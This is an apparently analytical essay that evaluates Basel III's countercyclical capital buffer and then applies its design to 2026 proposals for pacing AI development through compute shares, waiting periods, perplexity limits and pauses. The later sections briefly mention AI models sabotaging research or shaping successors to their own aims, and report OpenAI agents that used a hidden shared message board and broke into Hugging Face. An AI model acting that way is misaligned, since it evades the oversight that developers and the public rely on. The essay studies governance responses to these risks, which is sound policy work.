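The 2-point limit missed 5 of the 24 crises (21%), but none of the most severe. A year earlier, when banks still had time to respond, it missed 4. This record probably overstates the formula's accuracy, because the Basel Committee set the limits with these crises in mind.

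The Basel Committee attributes three of the misses, in Switzerland, Germany and Japan in 2007 and 2008, to exposures abroad. Germany's gap was 11 points below zero, so the formula would have required no buffer for loans to German borrowers. Reciprocity partly corrects this weakness. America's gap was above 10 points, so a German bank with a fifth of its lending there would have needed a buffer of 0.5%.

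Japan's crisis of 1992 counts as a hit, but a doubtful one. The country's credit-to-GDP gap averaged 11.8 points in the third year before the crisis, 7.1 in the second and 2.5 in the last. A supervisor who followed the formula would have required the full buffer and then cut it to about 0.1%, and the banks could have paid the released capital to shareholders before the crisis.

False alarms are harder to count, because a warning may simply be early. The Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008 and had partly foreign causes. Germany's gap would have triggered extra capital in the late 1990s, and no full crisis followed, though the Basel Committee points out that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. Counting strain as well as crises would improve the formula's record on false alarms, but supervisors would then also have to count the episodes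 of strain it missed.

The other candidates had clearer faults. House and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends well before banks got into trouble, so a buffer based on them would have shrunk too soon. Supervisors couldn't use low losses to tell a healthy expansion from a reckless one. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky companies pay to borrow, would have led American supervisors to build a larger buffer before the 2001 recession than before the crisis of 2007.

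### Trends that change with hindsight

Federal Reserve economists Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US credit-to-GDP gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later from all the data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. For most of the filters they tried, the two versions had opposite signs 25% to 40% of the time.

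Corrections to the credit and GDP figures caused little of this. The trouble comes from estimating a trend at the end of a series, where nobody yet knows whether a rise will last. Suppose the ratio climbs to 130 and the filter puts the trend at 118, a gap of 12. If the climb continues for years, the filter will later treat much of it as trend and might revise the old figure to 126. The gap shrinks to 4, and the suggested buffer from 2.5% to about 0.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

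Edge and Meisenzahl then examined the effects of false alarms, assuming that supervisors would act when the gap was in the top tenth of its history. With every filter they tried, the gap still looked excessive in hindsight in at most 40% of the quarters that would have triggered action at the time. Two of the false alarms came in late 2001 and mid-2003, when the American economy was weak. A 2-point buffer in 2001 would have left American banks up to $58.8 billion short of capital if they also wanted to keep a further 1% in reserve. Another study found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital, so a shortfall of $58.8 billion would reduce lending by about $109 billion. Edge and Meisenzahl expected interest rates on loans to rise only modestly.

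Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap is meant to predict crises, and it can do that without matching a trend calculated later. They also tested a gap calculated with hindsight, as if supervisors had known the future path of the credit ratio. It predicted crises better only in the last year before they began. At the horizons that matter for building capital, the gap calculated from data available at the time did much better.

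Whether the 2003 alarm was false depends on the standard. Edge and Meisenzahl call it false because the final gap was not unusually high. But researchers who test warning indicators usually accept a signal up to five years before a crisis, and the US crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, a little over four years after the alarm. By that standard the alarm was correct, though early. The 2001 alarm came nearly six years before the crisis and was false by either standard.

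I find the reply convincing as a defence of the gap's average record, but it is less helpful to a supervisor who has to justify a particular increase. She can't show that credit is excessive when next year's data may change what counted as normal. Researchers have tried to steady the trend by adding five years of forecasts to the data. This worked well for Norway, but in a South African study it made the gap a worse guide, especially during strong booms.

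### A requirement that can rise in a recession

The credit-to-GDP ratio rises when GDP falls, even if nobody borrows more. Suppose credit is 150 and GDP is 100. If GDP falls by 4%, the ratio goes from 150% to about 156%. Because the trend would hardly move, a gap of 2 points would rise to about 8, and the suggested buffer would go from zero to nearly 2% during a recession.

Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, compared the credit-to-GDP gap with GDP growth in seven large economies from 1986 to 2009. The correlation was negative in every country except the United States, and averaged −0.21. Credit lags behind the economy, particularly in downturns, and the credit-to-GDP ratio then takes more time to fall below its trend. They concluded that a buffer that mechanically followed the gap would tend to raise capital requirements in bad times and lower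 them in good times.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis repeated the exercise for 53 countries from 1980 to 2013 and found a much weaker correlation of −0.08. When they excluded periods when the gap was too low to require a buffer and periods just after a crisis, when supervisors would have released the buffer, the correlation was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Britain, the same exclusions raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.44.

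The second exclusion takes for granted part of what the objection disputes. Repullo and Saurina criticized a buffer that follows the formula mechanically, and such a buffer would do the most harm in the two years after a crisis, as Britain's gap of 23.8 in early 2009 shows. The reply works if somebody releases the buffer in time. The Basel Committee accepts that condition and advises supervisors to disregard a gap that has risen only because GDP has slowed or fallen.

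The two sides also disagree about what the buffer is for. In 2008, G20 leaders asked for reforms that would stop bank regulation from deepening recessions. Ordinary capital requirements deepen recessions because loans look riskier during them, so banks need more capital for the same loans. Repullo and Saurina complain that nothing else in Basel III deals with this problem, and propose adjusting minimum requirements in line with GDP growth. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis answer that the buffer is meant for the financial cycle, the longer rise and fall of credit and property prices that often ends in a banking crisis.

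That is a fair account of the buffer's purpose, but it does not address the G20's original request. A political difficulty also remains. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledge that a supervisor who raises requirements in a recession will meet stiff resistance even if credit is excessive. They think the economic damage would be small, citing median estimates that an extra percentage point of capital lowers GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%.

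A Finnish proposal would replace current GDP in the credit-to-GDP ratio with its five-year average, so that a sudden recession moves the ratio less. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that this could remove some false alarms but made the gap between the ratio and its trend a slightly worse predictor overall.

### Economies where credit is changing quickly

Using the trend as a benchmark assumes that a country's past is a guide to how much credit it can sustain. This makes less sense in a country where most people are getting bank accounts and mortgages for the first time. There, fast credit growth may be a sign of development, and a higher capital requirement could slow that development.

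The filter gradually builds a steady expansion into the trend, which limits the harm to the signal. Only a sudden acceleration opens a large gap. But the filter also builds a dangerous boom into the trend if the boom lasts long enough, so the gap narrows even though the debt remains.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested the credit-to-GDP gap separately in emerging economies. It predicted crises better than chance, but less well than in rich countries, and more than three years before a crisis it was only marginally better than chance. They suspect this is because the emerging-economy samples included no more than 10 crises. They may be right, but samples that small are also too small to show that the gap works well in emerging economies.

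Short records also make the gap less reliable. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated 100 credit histories and calculated the gap twice for each, once using the full history and once starting five years later. After ten years of overlap, the two versions still differed by up to 4 points in the middle half of cases. Where the buffer rises with the gap, a 4-point difference changes the buffer by 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. Usually, however, the buffer was unaffected, because the two gaps were often both below 2 or both above 10. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recommend waiting for at least ten years of data.

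A sudden jump in the figures can distort the trend for longer. Japan's credit series jumped by about 10 points in 1998 only because statisticians changed how they compiled it. In the simulations, an uncorrected break of that size took more than 20 years to disappear from the gap. Real events can have a similar effect, as when a collapsing currency and mass defaults pushed Indonesia's ratio up by 50 points during the Asian financial crisis. A swing like that could affect the measured gap for around ten years.

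The limits fit some countries better than others. A rise of 10 percentage points is a 5% increase where credit is 200% of GDP, but a 25% increase where it is 40%. Credit can therefore grow proportionally much faster in a country with little existing debt before the formula requires any extra capital. The Basel Committee kept the same limits for all countries because it found no sign that the best values depended on a country's income.

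### Lending that moves outside banks

If banks have to hold more capital, some of their borrowers may go to investment funds, finance companies or the bond market. The Basel Committee anticipated this by counting credit from every source in the credit-to-GDP ratio. When a company replaces a bank loan with a bond, the ratio and the buffer stay the same, so banks as a group can't lower the requirement by passing their business to others.

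The broad measure also predicts crises better than bank lending alone. Banks can suffer from a boom they didn't finance, for example when overextended borrowers default on all their debts at once or falling house prices reduce the value of every lender's collateral.

This solves the measurement problem, but lenders outside banking still don't have to hold the buffer. If they finance a boom, the formula raises capital requirements for banks but not for them. That protects banks, which is the stated purpose, but it could also shift more lending to nonbank lenders. A country that wanted to restrain the boom itself would need rules for those lenders too.

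Data on total credit aren't available everywhere. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had them for 32 of their 53 countries and had to use bank credit for the rest. In a country with only bank figures, a shift to other lenders would lower the measured gap, and the safeguard against avoidance would fail.

Using the gap as an official guide could weaken it in another way. If supervisors respond to a high gap and banks survive the bust as a result, the high gap will look like a false alarm. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis would regard this as success and see no reason to drop the guide. They are probably right, but the gap's record after adoption can't be read in the same way as its record before. This has hardly been a problem so far, because few supervisors have followed the formula.

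### Little to release in 2020

European countries wrote the buffer into law in 2014. According to *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025), many had a negative credit-to-GDP gap from 2015 to 2019, so the formula gave them no reason to require extra capital.

Negative gaps were partly caused by the previous boom. A long rise in credit eventually pulls up the trend, which keeps rising after credit has stopped growing. In the second quarter of 2009, Britain's ratio was 170.7, and its trend was 149.7 and rising by more than 2 points a quarter. If the ratio had stayed there and the trend had kept rising by 2 points a quarter, the gap would have turned negative in less than three years.

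A large negative gap delays the next warning. If the gap is −15, credit has to rise 17 points more than its trend before the formula gives a buffer above zero, and a country could have a substantial new boom in that time. But other indicators didn't show excessive credit growth in the years before 2020 either, so the low buffers in those years don't prove that the gap failed to detect a boom.

When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, European authorities lowered or fully released their buffers. But buffer rates had stayed low, so there was little capital to free. Döme and Sigmund report that this limited build-up made the releases less effective than they could have been.

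The credit-to-GDP gap was designed to signal crises that follow credit booms. The pandemic crisis did not follow one, so failing to predict it was not a flaw in the gap. The mistake was to make the only buffer designed for release depend entirely on that one kind of risk.

### What supervisors did, and what the formula would have done

Döme and Sigmund also examined what determined the buffers in the European Union, Norway and Iceland from the end of 2014 to the end of 2023. They found that the authorities followed neither the Basel formula nor the additional variables recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The strongest influence was whether a country had decided to keep a positive buffer in normal times. How it funded banking supervision also mattered.

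The first result is partly built in, since a country that has adopted a positive normal rate will tend to have a positive rate. The formula also gave zero for the many countries with negative gaps, so it could do little to explain why their buffers differed. Still, two earlier studies that Döme and Sigmund cite also found that the gap had no significant effect. In one, by Edge and Liang, countries were more likely to raise the buffer if credit was growing and if they had stronger institutions for supervising the financial system as a whole. In the other, by Herz and Keller, house price growth over five years and the share of bad loans mattered.

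Yet Döme and Sigmund calculate that if European authorities had followed the formula before the financial crisis, banks would have had about €289 billion of extra capital in 2006. That is more than the about €240 billion that EU governments spent supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017.

Döme and Sigmund conclude that banks would have had enough capital to avoid government help. The totals support a weaker claim, because capital in one bank doesn't cover losses in another. A bank in a country with a huge credit boom might have had more than it needed while a German bank that lost money abroad had too little. The calculation also assumes that supervisors would have raised the requirement year after year during a popular boom, which they have seldom done since. And the Basel Committee chose the formula's limits partly to fit this crisis. Even so, an extra €289 billion would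 surely have reduced the cost to governments, and nobody has shown that the discretionary decisions made since 2014 would have produced anything close to that amount.

### A positive buffer in normal times

After 2020 many authorities stopped waiting for the credit-to-GDP gap to widen and adopted a positive cycle-neutral buffer, a rate above zero that applies when risks are neither high nor unusually low. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) allows this approach but doesn't require it. According to the restated guidance, sudden shocks can have nothing to do with credit, and banks need capital that supervisors can release when such shocks occur.

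A neutral rate differs from a higher permanent minimum because the supervisor can lower it when needed. Banks are supposed to be able to use their other buffers in a crisis, but they hesitate because falling below a regulatory requirement brings restrictions and may alarm investors. They seem more willing to keep lending when the supervisor has lowered the requirement. Döme and Sigmund cite evidence for this and report that the European Central Bank also sees benefits in building the buffer earlier.

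Suppose a country sets a neutral rate of 1% and its banks have €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. The banks would hold a €5 billion buffer that the supervisor could release at any time, whatever the gap. Under the original formula, they would hold no buffer until the gap passed 2 points. If the gap reached 10 points, the supervisor could raise the rate from 1% to 2.5%, a smaller increase than one from zero.

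The neutral buffer reflects two limits of the proxy. A low gap suggests only that one known cause of a crisis is absent, so the banking system may still be unsafe. Even when the gap does give a warning, late data, a year's notice and official hesitation may leave too little time to act. Supervisors therefore require banks to hold some of the buffer all the time, accepting a cost in every calm year so that they depend less on the forecast.

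Regulators still use the credit-to-GDP gap to measure credit booms. The neutral rate is more like insurance against risks they fail to detect, and they now use the gap to decide how much to add to it. The right neutral rate is still in dispute, because capital that is cheap to hold in one banking system may restrict lending in another. A very high neutral rate would also leave little room to raise the buffer in an actual boom before it reached 2.5%, the level above which reciprocity is no longer compulsory.

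### Rules and discretion

The Basel Committee intended supervisors to use judgment alongside the formula. They must calculate and publish the gap, but they may choose a different buffer from the one the formula gives if they explain why. The restated guidance of 2026 keeps the original statement that the gap "does not need to play a dominant role" in their decisions. In 2014, for example, the Bank of England introduced a framework with 18 core indicators, including the gap.

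Supervisors have good reasons to use discretion. Combinations of indicators predict crises better than the gap does, and a supervisor may know that a jump in the figures comes from a statistical revision. A mechanical rule can also set the buffer too low or too high. In the cases above, it would have removed most of Japan's buffer before the crisis of 1992 and kept Britain's at its maximum in 2009.

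But discretion also has a bad record. Money and Banking's *Time-varying Capital Requirements*, a commentary on the Basel buffer, argues that requirements which officials vary at their discretion are attractive in theory but unlikely to work in practice. Raising a requirement has an immediate cost that banks and borrowers will complain about, while the benefit is protection against a crisis that may be years away or never come. An official who does nothing is rarely blamed until the crisis arrives. She also has 18 indicators to choose from and can usually find one that supports waiting.

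Drehmann and Tsatsaronis hope that a published gap will constrain this judgement, because an authority that departs from it has to explain why in public. They also expect strong evidence for any claim that a particular country is an exception. Most countries have two crises or fewer on record, so a supervisor who says that the gap doesn't work in their country has almost no evidence for it. The European findings suggest that this constraint has been weak, since the gap made no detectable difference to authorities' decisions.

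Some economists would automate the release instead. The Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) suggests that the buffers' effect on the economy may be small and considers a buffer that falls automatically in every recession. Banks could then count on relief without guessing what officials will do. But GDP can be slow to reflect financial trouble. The Basel Committee notes that the economies of Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States kept growing for over a year after the 2007 crisis began, so a rule tied to recessions would have released the capital late.

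Under a neutral buffer, banks build up a basic amount by rule, so officials avoid the decision they find hardest, raising requirements during a boom. Officials keep discretion over when to release the buffer. Every indicator the Basel Committee tested was unreliable for guiding the release, and officials face much less political resistance to it because few banks object to a lower requirement. Going above the neutral rate in a boom still depends on officials being willing to act on the credit-to-GDP gap.

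## Countercyclical triggers for AI

An AI version of the bank buffer would tighten a requirement while models were improving unusually fast and loosen it later. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that copies the buffer, but several proposals from the second half of 2026 have some of its parts. The usual term for their aim is "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (2026), defines this as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

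Bank supervisors had to settle six things before they could run a buffer, and AI lawmakers would face the same list.

| Element | Bank buffer | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Private credit as a share of GDP | What should officials measure? |
| Reference path | The long-run trend of that share | What value would be normal? |
| Activation level | 2 points above the trend | How far from normal is too far? |
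| Response | Up to 2.5% of extra capital | What must developers do? |
| Decision-maker | The national supervisor | Who raises the requirement? |
| Release rule | The supervisor's judgement | When does the requirement fall again? |

California's law on frontier models has an indicator (training compute), an activation level (10^26 operations) and a response (certain duties for developers that exceed that level). But it doesn't compare training compute with a normal path or lighten the duties when the danger recedes.

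### A capability index and its trend

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Suppose lawmakers took the index's usual growth as the reference path and tightened a requirement whenever the leading model got ahead of it. (Only the scores and growth rates here are Epoch AI's. The rule is an invented illustration.) The calculation would be

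gap = latest score − (starting score + yearly trend × years elapsed).

About 13 months passed between the two models. Epoch AI has published growth rates of about 14 and 15 points a year, for slightly different periods.

| Trend, points a year | Expected score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 165.2 | 167 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 166.3 | 167 | 0.8 |

If the activation level were 1.5 points, developers would face the tighter requirement under one trend but not the other, although both fairly describe the same history. The gap also depends on the starting point. If GPT-5 was slightly ahead of the trend in 2025, a path that starts from its score is too high and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

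A more serious problem is that steady growth never triggers this rule. If the index rises by exactly 15 points a year, the gap stays at zero however capable the models become. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon once it scores 180. If the leading model's score rose on trend from 167, it would reach 180 in about ten months without triggering any requirements.

Bank supervisors can ignore the level of credit because many countries safely sustain high private debt, but a dangerous AI ability is just as dangerous when it develops at the expected time.

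Letting the trend adapt, as the Basel Committee's filter does, makes this worse. In the next example, the index's growth rises from 15 to 25 points a year, and officials treat the average of the previous three years as normal.

| Year | Rise in the index | Normal rise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 25 | 21.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

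By the fifth year, officials would lift the requirement. Models would still be improving two thirds faster than before, and the index would be 40 points above its old path.

A deviation from trend is still worth watching if the worry is how fast AI is advancing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could leave safety researchers and governments too little time to respond, even if no single model had crossed a known danger level.

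But a gap of 1 or 2 points on Epoch AI's index is hardly a sign of drastic acceleration. OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text shows a steep acceleration in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A regulator would have made opposite decisions that year depending on which indicator it used. Epoch AI can also score only the models it has access to. If companies keep their best models in-house for longer, as Anthropic has begun to do, the public index could flatten while capability keeps rising.

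Lawmakers could instead compare capability with safeguards. Suppose the best models score 167 today and safeguards are just good enough for them, but capability grows by 15 points a year while safeguards improve by the equivalent of 12. After two years, models would be 6 points beyond what the safeguards could handle, even though capability had stayed on trend. This gap is a much closer measure of the hazard, but calculating it requires an index of safeguards, which nobody has.

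### Minimum shares of computing power

The closest AI equivalent to a bank buffer is a pair of minimum requirements proposed by Lifland and colleagues. An AI company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. The government would measure the capabilities of leading models, perhaps with Epoch AI's index and some private tests that developers couldn't prepare for, and adjust the two minimums accordingly. Lifland and colleagues spent about a week on the proposal and call it tentative.

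If both figures are shares of a company's whole computing power, at most 5% remains for everything else, including secret work on more capable models. That is a severe restriction, but the amount of compute it leaves depends on the company's size. A company with a million chips would have up to 50,000 left. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 50,000 Nvidia H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. If the company doubled its chips, the remainder would also double, so officials would need to keep raising the minimums to hold private training compute constant.

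The minimum for safety research resembles the bank buffer more than a cap on training does. Banks can keep lending while a buffer is in force if they hold more capital, in an amount that grows with their lending. A developer under a 25% minimum could also keep training, but if it grew from one million chips to two million, it would have to increase the chips used for published safety research from 250,000 to 500,000. A cap of 10^27 operations per training run would stay the same as the company grew, and a developer just below it could devote nothing to safety. Officials can also raise or lower a percentage in small steps, while a cap either allows a training run or forbids it.

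A schedule copied from Basel's, with invented percentages, might be

minimum safety share = 10% + 15% × (gap − 2) / (10 − 2),

with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 25%. A gap of 1 or 2 points would leave the minimum at 10%, and a gap of 6 would raise it to 17.5%. The floor would do the job of the neutral buffer that many bank supervisors now require in calm years. It would matter even more for AI, because with growth on trend the formula would never ask for more than the floor.

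Developers could also respond faster than banks. A bank needs up to a year to build capital from its profits, while a developer can reassign chips within days or weeks. This speed matters because, over a year's notice, the index would rise by almost as much as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The resemblance to bank capital is limited, because capital stays on the books until a loss arrives and then absorbs it whatever the cause. Computing time is gone once the company has used it, leaving research that may or may not help. A developer could redirect its safety chips to investigating an incident or repairing vulnerable software, which is the nearest equivalent to drawing on a buffer, but it has no reserve that can cancel a harm the way capital absorbs a loss.

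Most of the slowing in this proposal would come from the minimum for outside customers, since chips reserved for them can't train new models. Customers would lose little at first and might pay less. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check their chip use. The auditors would also have to watch for sales to affiliates, or to a friendly customer that does AI research and passes the results back.

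Auditors would check only that the company had published the code and outputs of the work done with its safety allocation, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether that work counted as safety research, which is often hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. If a developer used the allocation to improve its models, its competitors could use the published improvements too.

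### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

As an alternative to minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues would limit which models a company may use for AI research. Their best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months before the company uses it this way. This would slow progress and delay the point when a company's AI is capable enough to sabotage the company's research or shape the next model to the AI's own aims.

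*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a milder rule, a speed limit on self-improvement, as one of five principles for legislation. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and exempts safety work.

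How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model takes 120 days of research with the old model's help, and the new model makes that research s times as fast. If the company has to use the old model for the first w days, the wait delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

The table shows the total time in each case.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
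|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 25 | 66 | 93 |

The wait has no effect when new models don't help with research, and it matters most when they help a great deal. It therefore becomes stricter automatically as self-improvement speeds up, and officials don't need to calculate an index, estimate a trend or have the courage to raise a requirement during a boom. In this respect it is a better countercyclical rule than one modelled directly on Basel's.

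The same arithmetic suggests that Anthropic's own 14-day wait has a small effect. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The older model provides some of that help, so switching to the newest one should make progress less than twice as fast. On the assumptions in the table, the wait would then delay the next model by less than a week.

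Developers could weaken a waiting rule by improving a model in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Regulators would also have to decide when training ends, because companies often keep adjusting a model after they start using it. The exemption for safety work requires deciding what counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides this for itself.

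### Limits that rise with safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a movable ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the ceiling would rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether people can still supervise what models do.

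The main indicator would be perplexity, which expresses the prediction error from pre-training as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as a person guessing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's essay. He published OpenAI's own figures, which the company reports as the logarithm of perplexity.

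| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, of unknown kinds |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers normally do, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions, which had a log-perplexity of 0.76. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. This makes perplexity less useful as a warning of any particular danger, but it also supports his case for stopping at intervals to examine the models, since the developer may not be testing for the ability that appears.

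Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself points out. Companies use different data to calculate perplexity, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The measure also doesn't capture what developers add after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable. A company held back by a perplexity limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

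Nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach, and this would distort any trend. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the removable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes two fifths. Officials watching for unusually large falls would see these two as equal, although Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

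Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' perplexity scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

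Amodei also wants thresholds that depend on safeguards, but he would write them into law. As Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, the thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What developers must do | Who decides | What loosens it |
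|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues' compute shares | A capability index | Serve customers and publish safety research | Government, with outside auditors | A lower minimum |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | Keep it out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | Congress, with an agency able to extend it | The end of the period |
| Amodei's thresholds | Capability without matching safeguards | Stop training or deployment | Agencies or licensed testers | Better safeguards |
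| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests | Stop at the agreed limit | Developers, by agreement | A milestone in safety or monitoring |

OpenAI's version leaves the most undecided. Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman don't say what the starting limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what penalty a company would face for crossing the limit. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. Agreements between competitors to slow down may also be illegal without government support. Amodei raised this problem in September about coordination in general.

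Lifland and colleagues regard compute shares and research lags as imperfect proxies for risk, and would ideally limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate it, and the law might require each company to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, below 1% a month. That figure is only an example, but the choice of limit matters because a company at 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. For five such companies with independent risks, the combined risk would be about 45%. Unlike a compute share, a risk limit would reward developers for choosing safer methods, but the assessments are subjective. Its proponents accept that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them more easily than compute shares.

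### Compute as a trigger for a pause

The simplest option in Lifland and colleagues' plan is a temporary pause on making leading models more capable, including models that companies keep for internal use. The US government could order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would then need to check only whether any training was under way. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap, and they think the government could require some form of pacing now, with little preparation.

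Compute could also trigger a pause, because a regulator can learn the size of a training run in time to stop it. Companies that agree to stop need evidence that the others have stopped more than they need a precise measure of danger. Inspectors or a cloud company could provide that evidence, because they would notice a very large run.

Regulators could require a pause whenever a developer planned a training run ten times larger than any that outside evaluators had studied, and end the pause when the evaluators had finished with the previous generation. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, pauses would occur roughly every 20 months. If regulators also counted a threefold yearly gain from better training methods, pauses would occur roughly every 11 months. The rule would only prevent developers from going far beyond the range that anybody has examined, so regulators could apply it without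 a theory of where danger begins.

Koessler and colleagues would still object, because they don't think compute should determine whether a risky activity goes ahead. Recent progress strengthens the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If AI systems discover better training methods, capability could jump without any training run large enough to trigger a pause. Compute is therefore more useful for verifying a pause than for deciding whether one is needed.

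### Where the banking comparison fails

The Basel Committee could check its formula against 24 crises, but AI regulators have no catastrophes to check a formula against. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe had been 10% in each of the four years after ChatGPT's release, there would still have been about a 66% chance of getting through all four without one. Even at 50% a year, that chance would have been about 6%. The models also changed so much in that time that the early years are poor evidence about the later ones.

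Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, could supply part of the missing record. If companies report them consistently, researchers could eventually test whether they become more common when capability rises above an index's trend or advances faster than safeguards. For now, anyone who proposes an activation level is making a judgement and should probably say so in the rule.

The release rule is harder to apply to AI. Supervisors release the bank buffer in a crisis so that banks keep lending, but lifting AI restrictions during a catastrophe would free developers to build more of whatever was causing it. An AI requirement should fall when safeguards have caught up or when the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. A slump in AI investment doesn't meet either condition, because the chips and trained models remain.

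Pachocki's proposal comes nearest to a release rule. Under his proposal, developers would respect a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not specify a first limit or a date. The companies have not agreed on a milestone, and they could easily believe they had reached one when they hadn't. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

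A waiting period avoids that dispute by ending on a fixed date. Developers can plan around the date, but the restriction ends whether or not anyone has learned enough. Amodei's option to extend the period is a compromise between the two, and it leaves the agency with the same unpopular decision that bank supervisors have often postponed.

Bank buffers are also designed on the assumption that society will recover. Capital absorbs losses, other banks take over the failed bank's customers, and supervisors learn something for next time. Society can recover from some AI harms too, including most cyberattacks so far. But nobody can take back a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, and no reserve would compensate for a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population. The requirement has to prevent harms of this kind, which argues for an early trigger and for accepting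 many false alarms.

### The case against slowing down

Some researchers doubt that there is an acceleration to control. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who sees steady progress and little cause for concern. The small gap on Epoch AI's index gives their view some support. Their view is a strong argument against a pause, but a much weaker one against a waiting period, which imposes almost no burden if AI contributes little to AI research.

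Slowing AI development has a downside even for those who want it, because it could delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to bring many more cures. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason. Lifland and colleagues' rule requiring most chips to serve customers would reduce the harm, because people could keep using existing models for medical research. But a cure that depended on a more capable model could still be delayed.

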